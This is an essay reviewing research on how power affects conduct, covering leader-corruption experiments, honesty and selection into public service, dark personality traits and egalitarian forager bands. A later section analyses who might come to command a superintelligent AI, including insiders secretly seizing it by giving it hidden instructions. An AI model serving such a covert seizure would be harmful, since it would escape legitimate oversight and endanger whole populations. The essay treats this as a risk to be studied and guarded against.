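Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, argue that demand effects undermine much of this research. These effects occur when participants act on what they guess the experimenter expects. A participant who has just written a page about having power may keep playing the part when asked how she would divide some imaginary money. If she keeps most of it, the researchers may have learned only how she thinks powerful people behave. Researchers usually guard against this by having someone count the mentions of power in her essay, but that shows only that she followed the instructions.

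The objection is stronger for some experiments than for others. Galinsky and colleagues questioned participants after the fan experiment, and none suspected a connection between the essay and the fan. Turning off a fan also isn't an obvious way to act like a boss. But people can respond to a cue without noticing it, and beliefs about how the powerful should behave do seem to matter. Schaerer and colleagues describe a series of studies in which people who focused on how having power feels handled information less carefully than the powerless did, while those who focused on what others expect of the powerful handled it more carefully.

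As one remedy, Sturm and Antonakis recommend hints too subtle for participants to notice, such as seating them in the boss's chair, a method they associate with the psychologist John Bargh. This is not promising. In Bargh's most famous experiment of this kind, people walked away more slowly after working with words about old age, but Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) calculates that even the studies published by 2012 were compatible with anything from a slightly negative effect to a very large one.

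Studying people who already hold power avoids the guessing, but it brings back the selection effect. Sturm and Antonakis conclude that researchers should assign power at random and make it real, with money that participants actually win or lose.

Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist found in 2011 to have made up data over many years, co-wrote several papers on power. Sturm and Antonakis cite at least three of them, including one on the claim that powerful people judge others more harshly than they judge themselves. Stapel's name on a paper does not show that its data are false, since a co-author may have collected them, but a finding that rests only on those papers should carry little weight until someone else has repeated it.

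*Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, a 2009 paper by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, distinguishes power over other people from freedom from other people. It proposes that the two have opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on approach behavior. Mayiwar and Lai repeated one of its two studies in 2019. *Social and Personal Power*, a reply defending the original work, rejects their conclusions and argues that the new data largely support the 2009 paper. It concedes that the results on stereotyping were weaker, which it attributes to an unreliable measure. Stapel was not an author of the experiments with the cards, the fan or the dull task.

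### Managers who could punish

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis studied a more realistic kind of power. He had people manage workers, but only some of the managers could reward and punish them. According to Schaerer and colleagues, the managers who could do so, unlike the others, disparaged their workers, valued their work less and saw them as objects to manipulate.

This is a better comparison than the one between managers and subordinates because everyone in it was a manager, so neither the title alone nor the pleasure of being chosen can explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a manager who can cut someone's pay never finds out whether that person would have worked hard anyway. When the work goes well, the manager can credit the threat and conclude that the worker would be lazy without it. Kipnis later argued that using power repeatedly also gives people an inflated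 idea of themselves.

These findings are mostly about what managers thought of their workers, not how much the managers harmed them. Contempt still matters for restraint because people are less likely to feel guilty about hurting someone they look down on.

### Leaders with other people's money

The strongest of these experiments measured what leaders took. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) divided power into two parts and varied each separately: the number of people a leader can affect and the number of options the leader has.

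Their first study involved 478 business students in Switzerland. The researchers randomly made 162 of them leaders. The rest were followers, who sat in the same room but didn't know who their leader was and had no say. Each leader made one anonymous choice. By default, the leader got 220 points, worth real money, and a follower got 190. A leader with one follower could keep this split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 points while the follower lost 180. Leaders with three followers could gain the same amounts, but the followers shared the loss. Whenever a leader made a selfish choice, followers lost more in total than the leader gained.

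The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly.

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Leaders earned $15.60 on average for about a quarter of an hour, which is good money for a student.

In the second study, Bendahan and colleagues tested whether power would make people break a rule they had endorsed. They asked participants what a responsible leader ought to choose, and only about 3% picked the selfish option. The researchers told everyone this result, then had 168 of the students lead for 15 rounds. At first, each leader had one follower. The default paid the leader $2 and the follower $1.40, while the selfish option paid the leader $3 and the follower 20 cents.

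After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers. After ten, they also gained a new option that paid them $5 and left each of their three followers with 20 cents. The other 96 carried on as before. Among the leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage went from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. Among the others, it stayed at about 14%. The effect of the extra followers alone narrowly missed statistical significance, but the effect of the new option was clear.

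Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Of those who said so and then gained power, 81% made a selfish choice at least once in the last ten rounds. But so did 53% of those who said so and gained no extra power. Even these "low-power" leaders each had complete control over one person's pay, and nobody could identify them.

The design meets most of the objections to power primes. The researchers assigned power at random, the money was real, and the poll put pressure on everyone to behave well. The researchers asked 90 other students to judge whether the set-ups differed in power, so the leaders never had to answer questions about feeling powerful. John Antonakis, who co-wrote the critique of earlier experiments, also co-wrote this study. Participants in the second study could still have guessed what was expected of them, because the appearance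 of an attractive new option after ten rounds may have suggested that they should try it.

It is less clear that power changed anyone. Taking 50 points cost a single follower $1.20, but it cost each of three followers only 40 cents. Leaders with three followers may have felt that they were doing less harm to each person, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that officials who steal from public funds also take very little from each citizen.

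The fourth option raises a similar problem, which is easiest to see in the researchers' own model. They write a leader's satisfaction as

*U = L + lx − γ(p) · max(x − n, 0)*

Here *L* is the leader's starting pay, *x* is how far the leader goes in taking from others, and *l* is what the leader gains from each step. The norm allows the leader to go as far as *n*. Each step beyond that causes discomfort *γ(p)*, which the researchers assume shrinks as power, *p*, grows. The leader will break the norm if *l* is greater than *γ(p)*.

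In this model, a bigger prize alone doesn't change a leader's choice, because her discomfort grows in proportion to her gain. A leader who turns down 50 extra points would also turn down 150. If leaders with the fourth option behave more selfishly, power must have dulled their discomfort. But some of the discomfort may come from breaking the rule at all. Suppose that breaking it bothers a leader as much as losing 70 points would, regardless of how much she takes. She will turn down 50 points and accept 150, although nothing about her has changed. In that case, the larger prize would have outweighed the discomfort she already felt, and power would not have corrupted her, though her followers would be no better off.

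Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start. But the researchers found no sign that their selfishness grew more slowly than other people's when they gained power.

Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone in the participants' saliva before the game. Gaining power increased selfishness most among leaders with high testosterone, but it did so among those with low testosterone too. The researchers controlled for sex, which is important because the men averaged more than five times as much testosterone as the women. However, they did not change anyone's testosterone level, so something else that goes with it could be responsible. Mead (2018) took up the idea and proposed that a growing sense of entitlement links power to misconduct, especially in people with high testosterone. Dolan (2018) reports in *Testosterone increases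 narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* that Mead's study did connect higher testosterone with entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

### From a few dollars to years of rule

Together, the experiments with real stakes give fairly good evidence that people take more for themselves when they can affect more people and take bigger prizes. The evidence that feeling powerful makes people bolder in unrelated matters is weaker, and neither set of evidence comes from people with much power.

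Schaerer and colleagues report that 54% of the methods researchers have used to create differences in power rely on experiences such as recalling a past episode. Fewer than a third give people a role or control over resources. The participants are mostly students, and they usually meet the people they have power over once or never. An office manager deals with the same staff for years, needs their cooperation, and often has to explain decisions to someone higher up, which seems to make power-holders less selfish.

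The effect of adding followers should not simply be extrapolated to larger groups. In the first study by Bendahan and colleagues, going from one follower to three raised the chance of a selfish choice among leaders with three options by 22 percentage points, or 11 per extra follower. At that rate, the chance would reach 100% by the seventh follower, but many people supervise seven others without exploiting them.

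The effect could be larger in a ruler than in a student, because the prizes are bigger and there is time for contempt and bad habits to develop. It could also be smaller, because someone who already has everything gains less from taking more than a student does, and the excitement of giving orders may wear off. Researchers can't settle this by running longer games with slightly more money, since the largest prize they can afford is tiny compared with a national treasury.

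Leaders in these games were more like an AI's commander than an ordinary manager in one respect: their followers could not answer back, leave or retaliate, and nobody punished them for taking too much. But they were still under the authority of the experimenters, who decided how long the game lasted, how much money was in it and which three or four things a leader could do. A commander could set all of those, and no experiment has put a participant in that position.

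## Who is changed by power, and who ends up with it?

Some leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' money games never took the selfish option, even after gaining power. If power makes some people worse and others better, its average effect is a poor guide to how any particular ruler will behave, and it matters a great deal which kind of person tends to gain power.

### Does power amplify what is already there?

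Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh proposed in *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001) that power brings different goals to mind in different people. Someone with a communal orientation responds to other people's needs without tracking what they get in return, while someone with an exchange orientation expects to get back about as much as they give. In one experiment, students sat in either a professor's chair or a guest's chair and chose some of a set of exercises, knowing that another participant would have to do the rest. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work and exchange-oriented students left more of it for the other person.

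The idea is plausible, but the chair is the kind of cue Bargh was known for using, one that participants don't notice, and another of their experiments used words related to power in the same way. Replication Index reports that independent, preregistered studies have largely failed to reproduce effects of this kind. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, neither a word prime nor the usual essay significantly changed how much power people felt they had. There seems to be no large, preregistered replication of the chair experiment.

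Claims that an effect depends on personality also need particular care, because a researcher who tries enough personality traits will eventually find one that seems to separate the people who responded from those who didn't. According to Replication Index, some researchers who could not reproduce Bargh's old-age experiment published their results as discoveries about when the effect occurs.

In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, or how central being fair, caring or generous is to a person's idea of who they are. They surveyed working adults and ran an experiment in which students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, then took points for themselves from a shared pool. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 of a possible 10 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students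 with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

An experimenter who ignored moral identity would have averaged these groups and concluded that power did nothing, so a null result could hide a real effect. But this finding comes from an essay prime, with all the problems of that method, and the survey can't establish causation. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real control over other people's money and found that honest leaders' selfishness grew about as fast as everyone else's. Honesty and moral identity aren't the same trait, but theirs is the better experiment, and it doesn't support the idea that good character leads people to use power well.

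### Power as responsibility

Power-holders can see their position as a set of opportunities or as a set of duties. Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017), in *A matter of focus*, tested whether a small writing task could make the duties more noticeable. Seventy-six students wrote about something good that had happened either to themselves or to someone they knew. They then imagined organising a big sports event and made decisions that affected the athletes, such as whether to require drug tests. Those who had written about another person rated their feelings of responsibility 6.99 out of 9, against 6.36 for those who had written about themselves, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

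In the second experiment, with 85 students, the same exercise raised the ratings of imaginary managers from 5.95 to 6.57, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. It had no effect on the ratings of imaginary assistants. We can't tell from either result how the students would have treated a real athlete or assistant, because they could feel responsible without giving anything up.

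Earlier work that Scholl and colleagues review is closer to behaviour. Power-holders were more considerate when told to look after people's well-being than when told to get good results. They also treated others better when they were strongly committed to the relationship. An office can meet both conditions, because a manager's own boss can write the instructions and staff stay for years, but a ruler writes their own instructions and will never meet most of the people affected.

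*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), the largest collection of evidence on power and kindness, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom experimenters had made to feel more or less powerful. On average, power had no significant effect on helping, giving or cooperating, but its effect seemed to depend on whether other people could see the behaviour. The powerful were considerably more generous when others could see it (g = 0.75, read in the same way as Cohen's d) and somewhat less generous when nobody could (g = −0.37), although the interval for the second result just included zero. The analysis did not test the role of personality.

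If that pattern is real, much of the generosity of powerful people depends on the opinion of whoever is watching. But the evidence is thin, since only 10 of the 106 results involved visible behaviour and 13 involved hidden behaviour. The list of studies also contains more than a dozen results with a negative estimate and an entirely positive confidence interval, which is impossible, and four of these are among the 13 for hidden behaviour. Somebody should check the signs before anyone relies much on the figure for hidden behaviour.

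### Who wants a government job?

In the studies described so far, experimenters decided who got power. Outside the laboratory, people apply for it, and economists have studied whether dishonest people are more likely to apply.

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the numbers, earning more for higher ones. Nobody could prove any one report was false, but an honest student's rolls should total about 147, and the median student reported 164. About a third reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time.

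Students who claimed more than the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That difference alone could be due to chance, but a finer comparison using the students' full scores showed the link much more clearly. Students who kept more money instead of giving it to charity also tended to want government jobs.

To check whether the die game used with students also predicted corruption at work, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses. Researchers had been checking the nurses' attendance at random for two years, and nurses with above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. Their totals did not predict whether the doctors they worked with turned up, which makes it less likely that high totals simply reflected badly run clinics.

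In Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen to guess the result of a die roll and keep the guess in their heads. A computer then showed the roll, and the students reported what they had guessed, with a small payment for each match. After 40 rounds, the researchers estimated how often each student had cheated:

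*cheat rate = 6/5 × (correct guesses/40 − 1/6)*

Honest guessers are right a sixth of the time and so score about 0, while someone who claims to be right every time scores 1. A student who claims 20 correct guesses scores 0.4. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the others.

Pay seems to be part of the explanation. Graduates of these courses start on about $833 a month less in the Danish public sector than in the private sector. The students who cared most about wages cheated more and were less interested in public service, while those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested. These two differences accounted for about 30% of the gap in cheating. Barfort and colleagues also asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, and concluded that higher public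 pay would attract more of the dishonest ones. In many poorer countries with serious corruption, government jobs pay better than private ones, so the salary may draw people who are mainly after money.

Opportunities for bribery may matter as well. The same team's *A Formal Model of Corruption, Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2015) shows how either corruption or honesty could persist in a country's civil service. A corrupt service attracts dishonest recruits, who keep it corrupt, while a clean one deters them and stays clean. The Danish survey could not test this because it did not vary how corrupt the students thought the public sector was.

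Russia doesn't fit that explanation well. PONARS Eurasia's *Self-Selection into the Public Sector When Corruption Is Widespread* describes a study of 804 students at a leading Moscow university and another of 376 at a regional one. Corruption is common in Russia, yet 26% of the most honest quarter of the Moscow students wanted public jobs, compared with 21% of the least honest quarter. Results from Ukraine, where corruption is also high, resemble India's.

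The difference may lie in which public jobs people have in mind. The honest Russian students were drawn mainly to fields such as health, science and education, and much less clearly to the federal government. Hospital staff are public employees too, but unlike ministry officials, they don't decide who gets a pipeline contract. Jordan Gans-Morse, who wrote the PONARS Eurasia memo, also raises the possibility that Russian officials become corrupt after joining, which would mean the job changes them.

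Selection continues after hiring, as people decide whether to stay. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* cites research in which honest people tended to leave groups with unethical leaders, while dishonest people stayed.

### Who wins?

Wanting power isn't enough to get it, because it also depends on whom others prefer to give it to. Some research suggests that people mistake bad behaviour for strength, and see those who arrive late and put their feet on the table as more powerful. But *Self-Control Signals and Affords Power* (Wu, Smallman and Smith, 2024) found in seven studies that people saw those with more self-control as more powerful and were more willing to give them power, mostly because they seemed competent and assertive. People also gave more power to someone who beat a modest target than to someone who missed an ambitious one, although both had done the same thing.

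Kindness can also help people gain power. Wu and colleagues cite a study of student fraternities and sororities in which members whom others rated as warm and considerate gained power during the following year. Rule-breakers gained power too, but only if they broke the rules to help someone else.

This is mildly reassuring, because leaders with little self-control are more likely to abuse their staff. But self-control means acting on long-term goals instead of passing desires, and those goals may be terrible, so a leader can have self-control without restraint. For example, he might wait eleven years for the right moment to get rid of his rivals.

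Another weakness of elections is that voters have to judge promises. In the experiment described in *Honesty and Self-Selection into Cheap Talk* (2020), which had 308 participants according to the University of Bath's *Game theory experiment exposes trust issues in political campaigning*, would-be candidates first competed for a party's nomination, and the winners then made promises to voters that they were free to break. Dishonest people entered the race in disproportionate numbers, except when voters could see what had happened at the nomination stage. A laboratory election leaves out journalists, old enemies and party records that might expose a liar, but it also leaves out the much larger rewards of real office.

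### Dark traits and leadership

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who study risks of extreme suffering, worry about a smaller group of people. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they use "malevolence" for a cluster of four traits that tend to occur together:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends
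- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and of what one deserves
- psychopathy, a lack of empathy and remorse, often with boldness and impulsiveness
- sadism, pleasure in other people's suffering

Everyone has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with people who have a lot of them. They argue that such people are more likely to want power, that ruthlessness and charm help them get it, and that several of the worst dictators seem to have been among them. New technology could let such a ruler do more damage and stay in power much longer. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommend research on tests of malevolence that a clever person can't fake, and institutions that keep people who fail those tests away from great power.

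The argument is weakest on how much these traits help people gain power. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé, tested this for psychopathy. People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less likely to be effective ones. Both correlations were below 0.1 in size, too weak to support the popular picture of boardrooms full of psychopaths. But the people in such samples are mostly students and employees, so the results may not apply to someone who takes over a country, who has come through much harsher competition than a manager has.

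### How a rare trait becomes common among winners

Suppose 10,000 people compete for powerful positions, and 100 of them, or 1%, are ruthless. Each of the other 9,900 has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, so 99 of them win. If ruthlessness makes a person ten times as likely to win, 10 of the 100 ruthless candidates win. Of the 109 winners, 10 are ruthless, or about 9%.

In general, if a share *p* of candidates has a trait that multiplies the chance of winning by *k*, then

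*share of winners with the trait = kp / (kp + 1 − p)*

The table starts from 1% of candidates.

| How much the trait multiplies the chance of winning | Share of winners who have it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |

Nobody knows the right multiplier for a real contest, but Landay, Harms and Credé's result suggests it is low for ordinary leadership. Even if psychopathy and success had a correlation of 0.1 and both followed bell curves, the most psychopathic 1% of people would be only about twice as likely as average to be among the most successful 1%.

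Small advantages can compound, because a national leader has usually won many contests. If 1% of candidates were ruthless and ruthlessness doubled a person's chances in each of four rounds, ruthless candidates would be 16 times as likely as others to win all four, and about 14% of the final winners would be ruthless. But this assumes that ruthlessness helps equally in every round. Someone who betrays colleagues may do well until those colleagues talk to each other, and the decent candidates who reach the fourth round may be unusually good at spotting such a person.

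### Who might become a commander?

How someone comes to command a superintelligent AI matters more than the average character of politicians or executives. That person might lead the company that built it, head the government that took control of that company, or have given the AI secret instructions.

Secret seizure probably selects most strongly for ruthlessness, since most decent people would never attempt it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 insiders with the necessary access are ruthless. If one in ten of the ruthless would try, and one in a thousand of the rest, each group would make about ten attempts, so 1% of the insiders would account for about half of them. Some of the others who try might sincerely believe they are saving the world, and they could still do a great deal of harm.

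The founders and heads of AI companies reach their positions differently. They have to persuade investors, recruit talented people and work for years towards a distant goal, all of which reward self-control. Some of them may have entered the field out of concern for others. The Danish results suggest that low pay helps to keep a profession honest, and the top of the AI industry lacks that protection. The influence these positions offer could also attract both idealists and people who just want to be in charge.

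A country with thousands of senior officials can survive a few terrible ones, because the others can outvote or dismiss them. With a single commander, there is a 9% chance that the only person who matters is ruthless. If power also amplifies character, as DeCelles and colleagues think, the two problems would make each other worse, but the argument about selection does not depend on that.

Screening candidates would be difficult. When Hanna and Wang asked the nurses direct questions about bribery and success, the answers predicted neither their absences nor their results in the die game. A candidate for command of a superintelligent AI would have a much stronger motive than a nurse to give the answers screeners want.

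## What restrained powerful people in small ancestral groups?

A band of thirty hunter-gatherers can't do much to screen its leaders, because it may have only half a dozen adult hunters to choose from. But it can keep watching whoever leads, and anthropologists have recorded what such groups do when a member starts giving orders. Nobody can observe a band from 50,000 years ago, so most claims about how our ancestors handled power rest on these records of recent hunter-gatherers.

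### A hierarchy turned upside down

*Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) tries to explain why hardly anyone among recent nomadic foragers can give orders outside his own household, even though chimpanzees, gorillas, and human kingdoms and states all have dominant individuals who push the others around. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, thinks foragers do have the urge to dominate, but the people who would otherwise end up at the bottom join forces and hold down anyone who tries to rise above them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

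The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert curb a successful hunter's pride early. A hunter who has killed a large animal is expected to come home quietly and say that he saw nothing much. The people who go to fetch the meat then complain loudly that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. He said they use the insults to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

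Ownership rules also help restrain the best hunters. The man who owns the first arrow to hit the animal has to share out the meat, even if he wasn't on the hunt. Since the men often trade arrows, the best hunter frequently doesn't get to share out the meat from his own kill.

### From gossip to killing

Most of this control is mild. People in a band constantly gossip about one another's conduct, and everyone knows it. If gossip doesn't deter someone, ridicule may. When a man among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, tried to persuade others to work for him, they made it clear they found him funny. The Paliyans of India mocked men who invoked the gods to take charge in a crisis, and mocked the gods as well.

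People can also ignore a leader's orders. In the 1960s the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with the Utku, a band of about thirty Inuit in northern Canada, as the adopted daughter of a man named Inuttiaq. He led the church services and began telling the congregation when to stand. At first they stood, but more and more of them ignored him, and he stopped.

Briggs fared worse among the Utku, who feared any show of anger. She had once thrown a knife into a pile of fish because slush fell into her typewriter. Later, when visiting sportsmen ruined one of the band's two canoes and asked for the other, she argued with them heatedly. The Utku stayed polite, but for the next three months they rarely visited her. They relented after someone explained that she had been angry on their behalf.

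A band may prefer to separate itself from a more dangerous person. The Aranda in Australia sent an older man away for several weeks because he had tried to take over other people's ritual rights. It can be easier for everyone else to leave. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from belligerent men, and Geronimo's Apache followers deserted him when his policies became almost suicidal.

If nothing else works, the group may kill the offender. The Netsilik Inuit once executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. Bands often ask a close relative of the target to do it, because a killing by anyone else might start a feud. The Iliaura in Australia avoided that risk by handing over a quarrelsome man, whom they thought strong in magic, to a revenge party from another group.

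Boehm notes in a 1993 article, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, that a whole community can do this readily where the leader has no bodyguards or loyal police. Hunters already own weapons that can kill large animals, and even the strongest man has to sleep. But when some !Kung attacked a feared killer in daylight without much of a plan, other people were hurt too.

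### What Boehm counted

Boehm reviewed perhaps half of the relevant ethnographies available in English or French. In scores of books on foragers, he found a few dozen usable reports of people resisting a member who tried to dominate them. The reports came from five continents and included executions on three and desertions on two.

These numbers can't show how often bands succeeded. Boehm looked for the richest descriptions instead of drawing a sample, because he thought there were too few good reports for sampling to work. Many of the accounts of executions probably come from stories people told anthropologists, who rarely saw such a crisis during a stay of a year or two. Colonial governments also discouraged executions, so they may have been more common in earlier times.

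At least one bully seems to have gone unchecked for a while. Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described a physically powerful shaman who had killed repeatedly and whose frightened neighbours treated him with great respect. Boehm supposes that somebody stopped him after the explorers left. Boehm knows of no nomadic band in which such a man ruled for life or passed on his power, and says he would be happy to hear of one. Looking for such a case is a fair test of his view, but few observers have stayed with a band long enough to do it.

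### Did killing bullies make people tamer?

If groups killed their bullies for long enough, people prone to bullying would have left fewer children. Wrangham (2021) develops this idea, which he calls the execution hypothesis, in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an emotional response to a threat or an insult, as when a man punches someone who has shoved him. Proactive aggression is planned and can be calm, as when three men agree to ambush a fourth at the river.

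Wrangham, who studies chimpanzees and human evolution, thinks that executions have been selecting against reactive aggression for about 300,000 years, or at least 12,000 generations. If so, humans tamed themselves and acquired some of the traits that distinguish dogs from wolves. Human faces and teeth did become smaller over this period, as they tend to in domesticated animals, and some genes that affect both the face and temperament work differently in humans than they did in Neanderthals. But bones are only indirect evidence of temperament, and one comparison of fossil skulls found injuries in about 5% of both humans and Neanderthals, which gives no sign that humans fought less.

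Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on members of their own group, so Wrangham had to explain why this hasn't tamed them. He examined 13 severe attacks on males. In one, the dominant male, Pimu, bit the hand of a rival he was grooming. The two fought, and the rival left. Four other males then attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours, until he died. Their leader became the new dominant male.

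So another bully had taken the first one's place in the group. Across the attacks, Wrangham counted dominant males as attackers six times and as victims only three times. He found little sign that the attacks were planned. Humans, by contrast, can agree on a target beforehand and choose a moment when the target can't fight back, which puts the killers at little risk. Wrangham thinks this requires language, because the conspirators have to find out who is on their side before the target does.

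This also explains why the capacity for planned violence survived, since the executioners needed it and used it at little risk to themselves. Their killings would have weeded out men who lashed out at their neighbours, but would have been much less of a threat to patient men who could plot with allies. If Wrangham is right, humans evolved to start fewer fights without becoming less able to organise a murder. He also thinks people became quicker to punish anyone who didn't conform, because holding back could mark them as the next target.

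The hypothesis has serious gaps, several of which Wrangham lists himself. Nobody knows how often people executed each other in the Pleistocene, the long period of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago. Nobody seems to have modelled exactly when subordinates benefit from killing a dominant male. The hypothesis also requires our ancestors to have had sophisticated language before they became tamer, and nobody has a good explanation of why they would have had it when Neanderthals didn't.

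Other researchers have suggested that women chose gentler men, that groups shunned aggressive ones, or that bigger brains brought more self-control. Wrangham replies that a dominant male could have taken food and mates by force unless others could kill him. This is a good reply to the idea about women's choices, but it is less convincing against shunning, because a coalition strong enough to kill a man may also be strong enough to keep him away from food.

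Fear of the group may also have helped to produce conscience. In *The moral consequences of social selection* (2014), Boehm describes execution as the ultimate sanction in foraging bands and conscience as the means by which people control themselves. Someone who feels guilty at the thought of hiding food is less likely to hide any, and so less likely to be punished. A guilty person need not be merely calculating the odds of punishment, just as parents don't love their children for the sake of their genes, even though parental love probably evolved because it helped parents pass on those genes.

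### Being feared and being useful

A person can also gain high rank without frightening anybody. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance (rank gained through force or threats) from prestige (rank that others freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value). The psychologist Joey Cheng and her colleagues later found that both routes could bring influence among strangers solving a problem together.

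Dominance and prestige make different demands on the person at the top. A dominant man has to keep others afraid of him, which takes strength or allies, but he can be stingy and often wrong. A prestigious man has to keep being useful. When the Utku made plans, they gave extra weight to the views of a man they considered wise, but he couldn't compel anyone to follow him. Alaskan Inuit replaced the leader of a whaling boat if his crew went a whole season without a kill. People can therefore check a prestigious man every day, and much more gently than by executing him, because they lose almost nothing when they stop listening to him.

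The two can also occur in the same person. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich argue in *Dominance in humans* that social norms and coalitions limit how far people can rise by coercion alone, but that institutional power and authority tend to bring out dominance. Someone may earn a position by being helpful and then use it to threaten people. Netsilik shamans, for example, were supposed to heal the sick, but according to people who had lived among the Netsilik, a shaman who wanted a woman was likely to threaten her with illness.

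### How equal were ancestral groups?

All of this assumes that recent nomadic bands resemble ancient ones. The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought* traces this picture of ancient life to a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that it is too simple. They reviewed evidence from 34 regions and found that people without farming often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups than that picture allows.

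There is little direct evidence of how people in Africa organised their groups between about 130,000 and 12,000 years ago, so Singh and Glowacki rely partly on ecology. Some ancient people ate a lot of coastal food, which more recently has often supported large groups with hierarchies. This makes ancient hierarchies plausible, but it can't show that any particular group had one. Boehm points out that the Tolowa and Coastal Yurok of western North America lived in permanent villages and stored food, yet kept their leaders weak, while the Kwakiutl further north had a hierarchy.

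A few lavish burials from the last ice age also suggest that some people had high rank. Wengrow and Graeber propose in *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* that groups deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality, often with the seasons. On that view, a man who gave orders during the autumn hunt might have no right to give them in the spring.

If ancient societies varied this much, human psychology can't be adapted only to life among equals. People might have evolved to resist a bully in one setting and to obey, or become, a chief in another. Such variation weakens the execution hypothesis somewhat, because dominant men may have done very well in hierarchical groups, but doesn't refute it. Wrangham's process begins long before the period Singh and Glowacki discuss, so both could have happened.

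Researchers also disagree about what equality in a band consists of. *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) focuses less on how equal people are than on what they do to keep themselves roughly equal. People demand a share of food, pool risks, resist those who seek status, compete for a good reputation, decide things together and move to another camp when they are unhappy. Most of this serves their own interests, including their wish for status and independence. For example, a hunter may share an antelope because twelve people are asking for some, even if he isn't unusually generous.

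In their reply, *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou add that a person's social position affects how far he or she can take part in this restraint. Boehm's own cases support this, since the equality he describes is mainly among the men who head households, and in many bands husbands dominate their wives.

### Stored food and royal harems

Chiefdoms, with hereditary leaders who enjoyed special privileges, became increasingly common from about 5,000 years ago, and a few grew into early civilisations whose rulers were often despotic. Storable food probably helped. One man can't hoard an antelope for long because the meat rots, but a chief with a full granary can feed guards through the winter, and his subjects may not dare to leave that food behind. The Tolowa and Coastal Yurok show that people who stored food could still resist such rule.

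Men in small groups also used power to get women, but doing so was risky. The explorer Peter Freuchen knew of a bully who lived in a settlement of Inuit outcasts and took one man's wife, then another's. One of the husbands and another man killed him. A king with guards could take women at much less risk. In the 1980s the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared many societies and argued that despotic rulers used their power to acquire large harems and so have many children.

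Harems are easier to count than a ruler's children, and the chroniclers who described them often had reasons to exaggerate. Critics of this kind of research, such as the anthropologist Donald Symons, also objected that you can't tell what a man was trying to achieve from how many children he had. A king may have wanted sex, alliances with his wives' families or a display of wealth, without caring how many descendants he had.

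Despots don't always have harems, either. Henderson's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchies* quotes the sociologist Nicholas Christakis's estimate that humans were mostly monogamous until about 10,000 years ago, mostly polygynous (with some men having several wives) until about 2,000 years ago, and mostly monogamous since. The earliest date is close to a guess, because marriage leaves no direct trace in the fossil record. But the return to monogamy came long after states and kings had appeared, so powerful rulers and monogamous marriage can evidently coexist.

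### How much of the restraint was the leader's own?

We can't fully separate self-restraint from checks by others in the records from small groups, because those checks were nearly always present. The best comparison is between how men behaved towards the band and how they behaved at home, where the band mostly didn't interfere.

Inuttiaq, for example, was more domineering towards those who couldn't resist him. Briggs thought him an unusually intense man, with fantasies full of stabbings and whippings. All the Utku beat their dogs, but he beat his with unusual fury, and his wife seemed to hurry more than other wives to do what he wanted. Yet he never lost his temper with people, and when the congregation stopped standing up for him, he let it go. Fear of the band may explain the difference, but the Utku also thought a husband was entitled to give orders to his wife, so Inuttiaq may have sincerely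 believed that he could command her but not the rest of the band.

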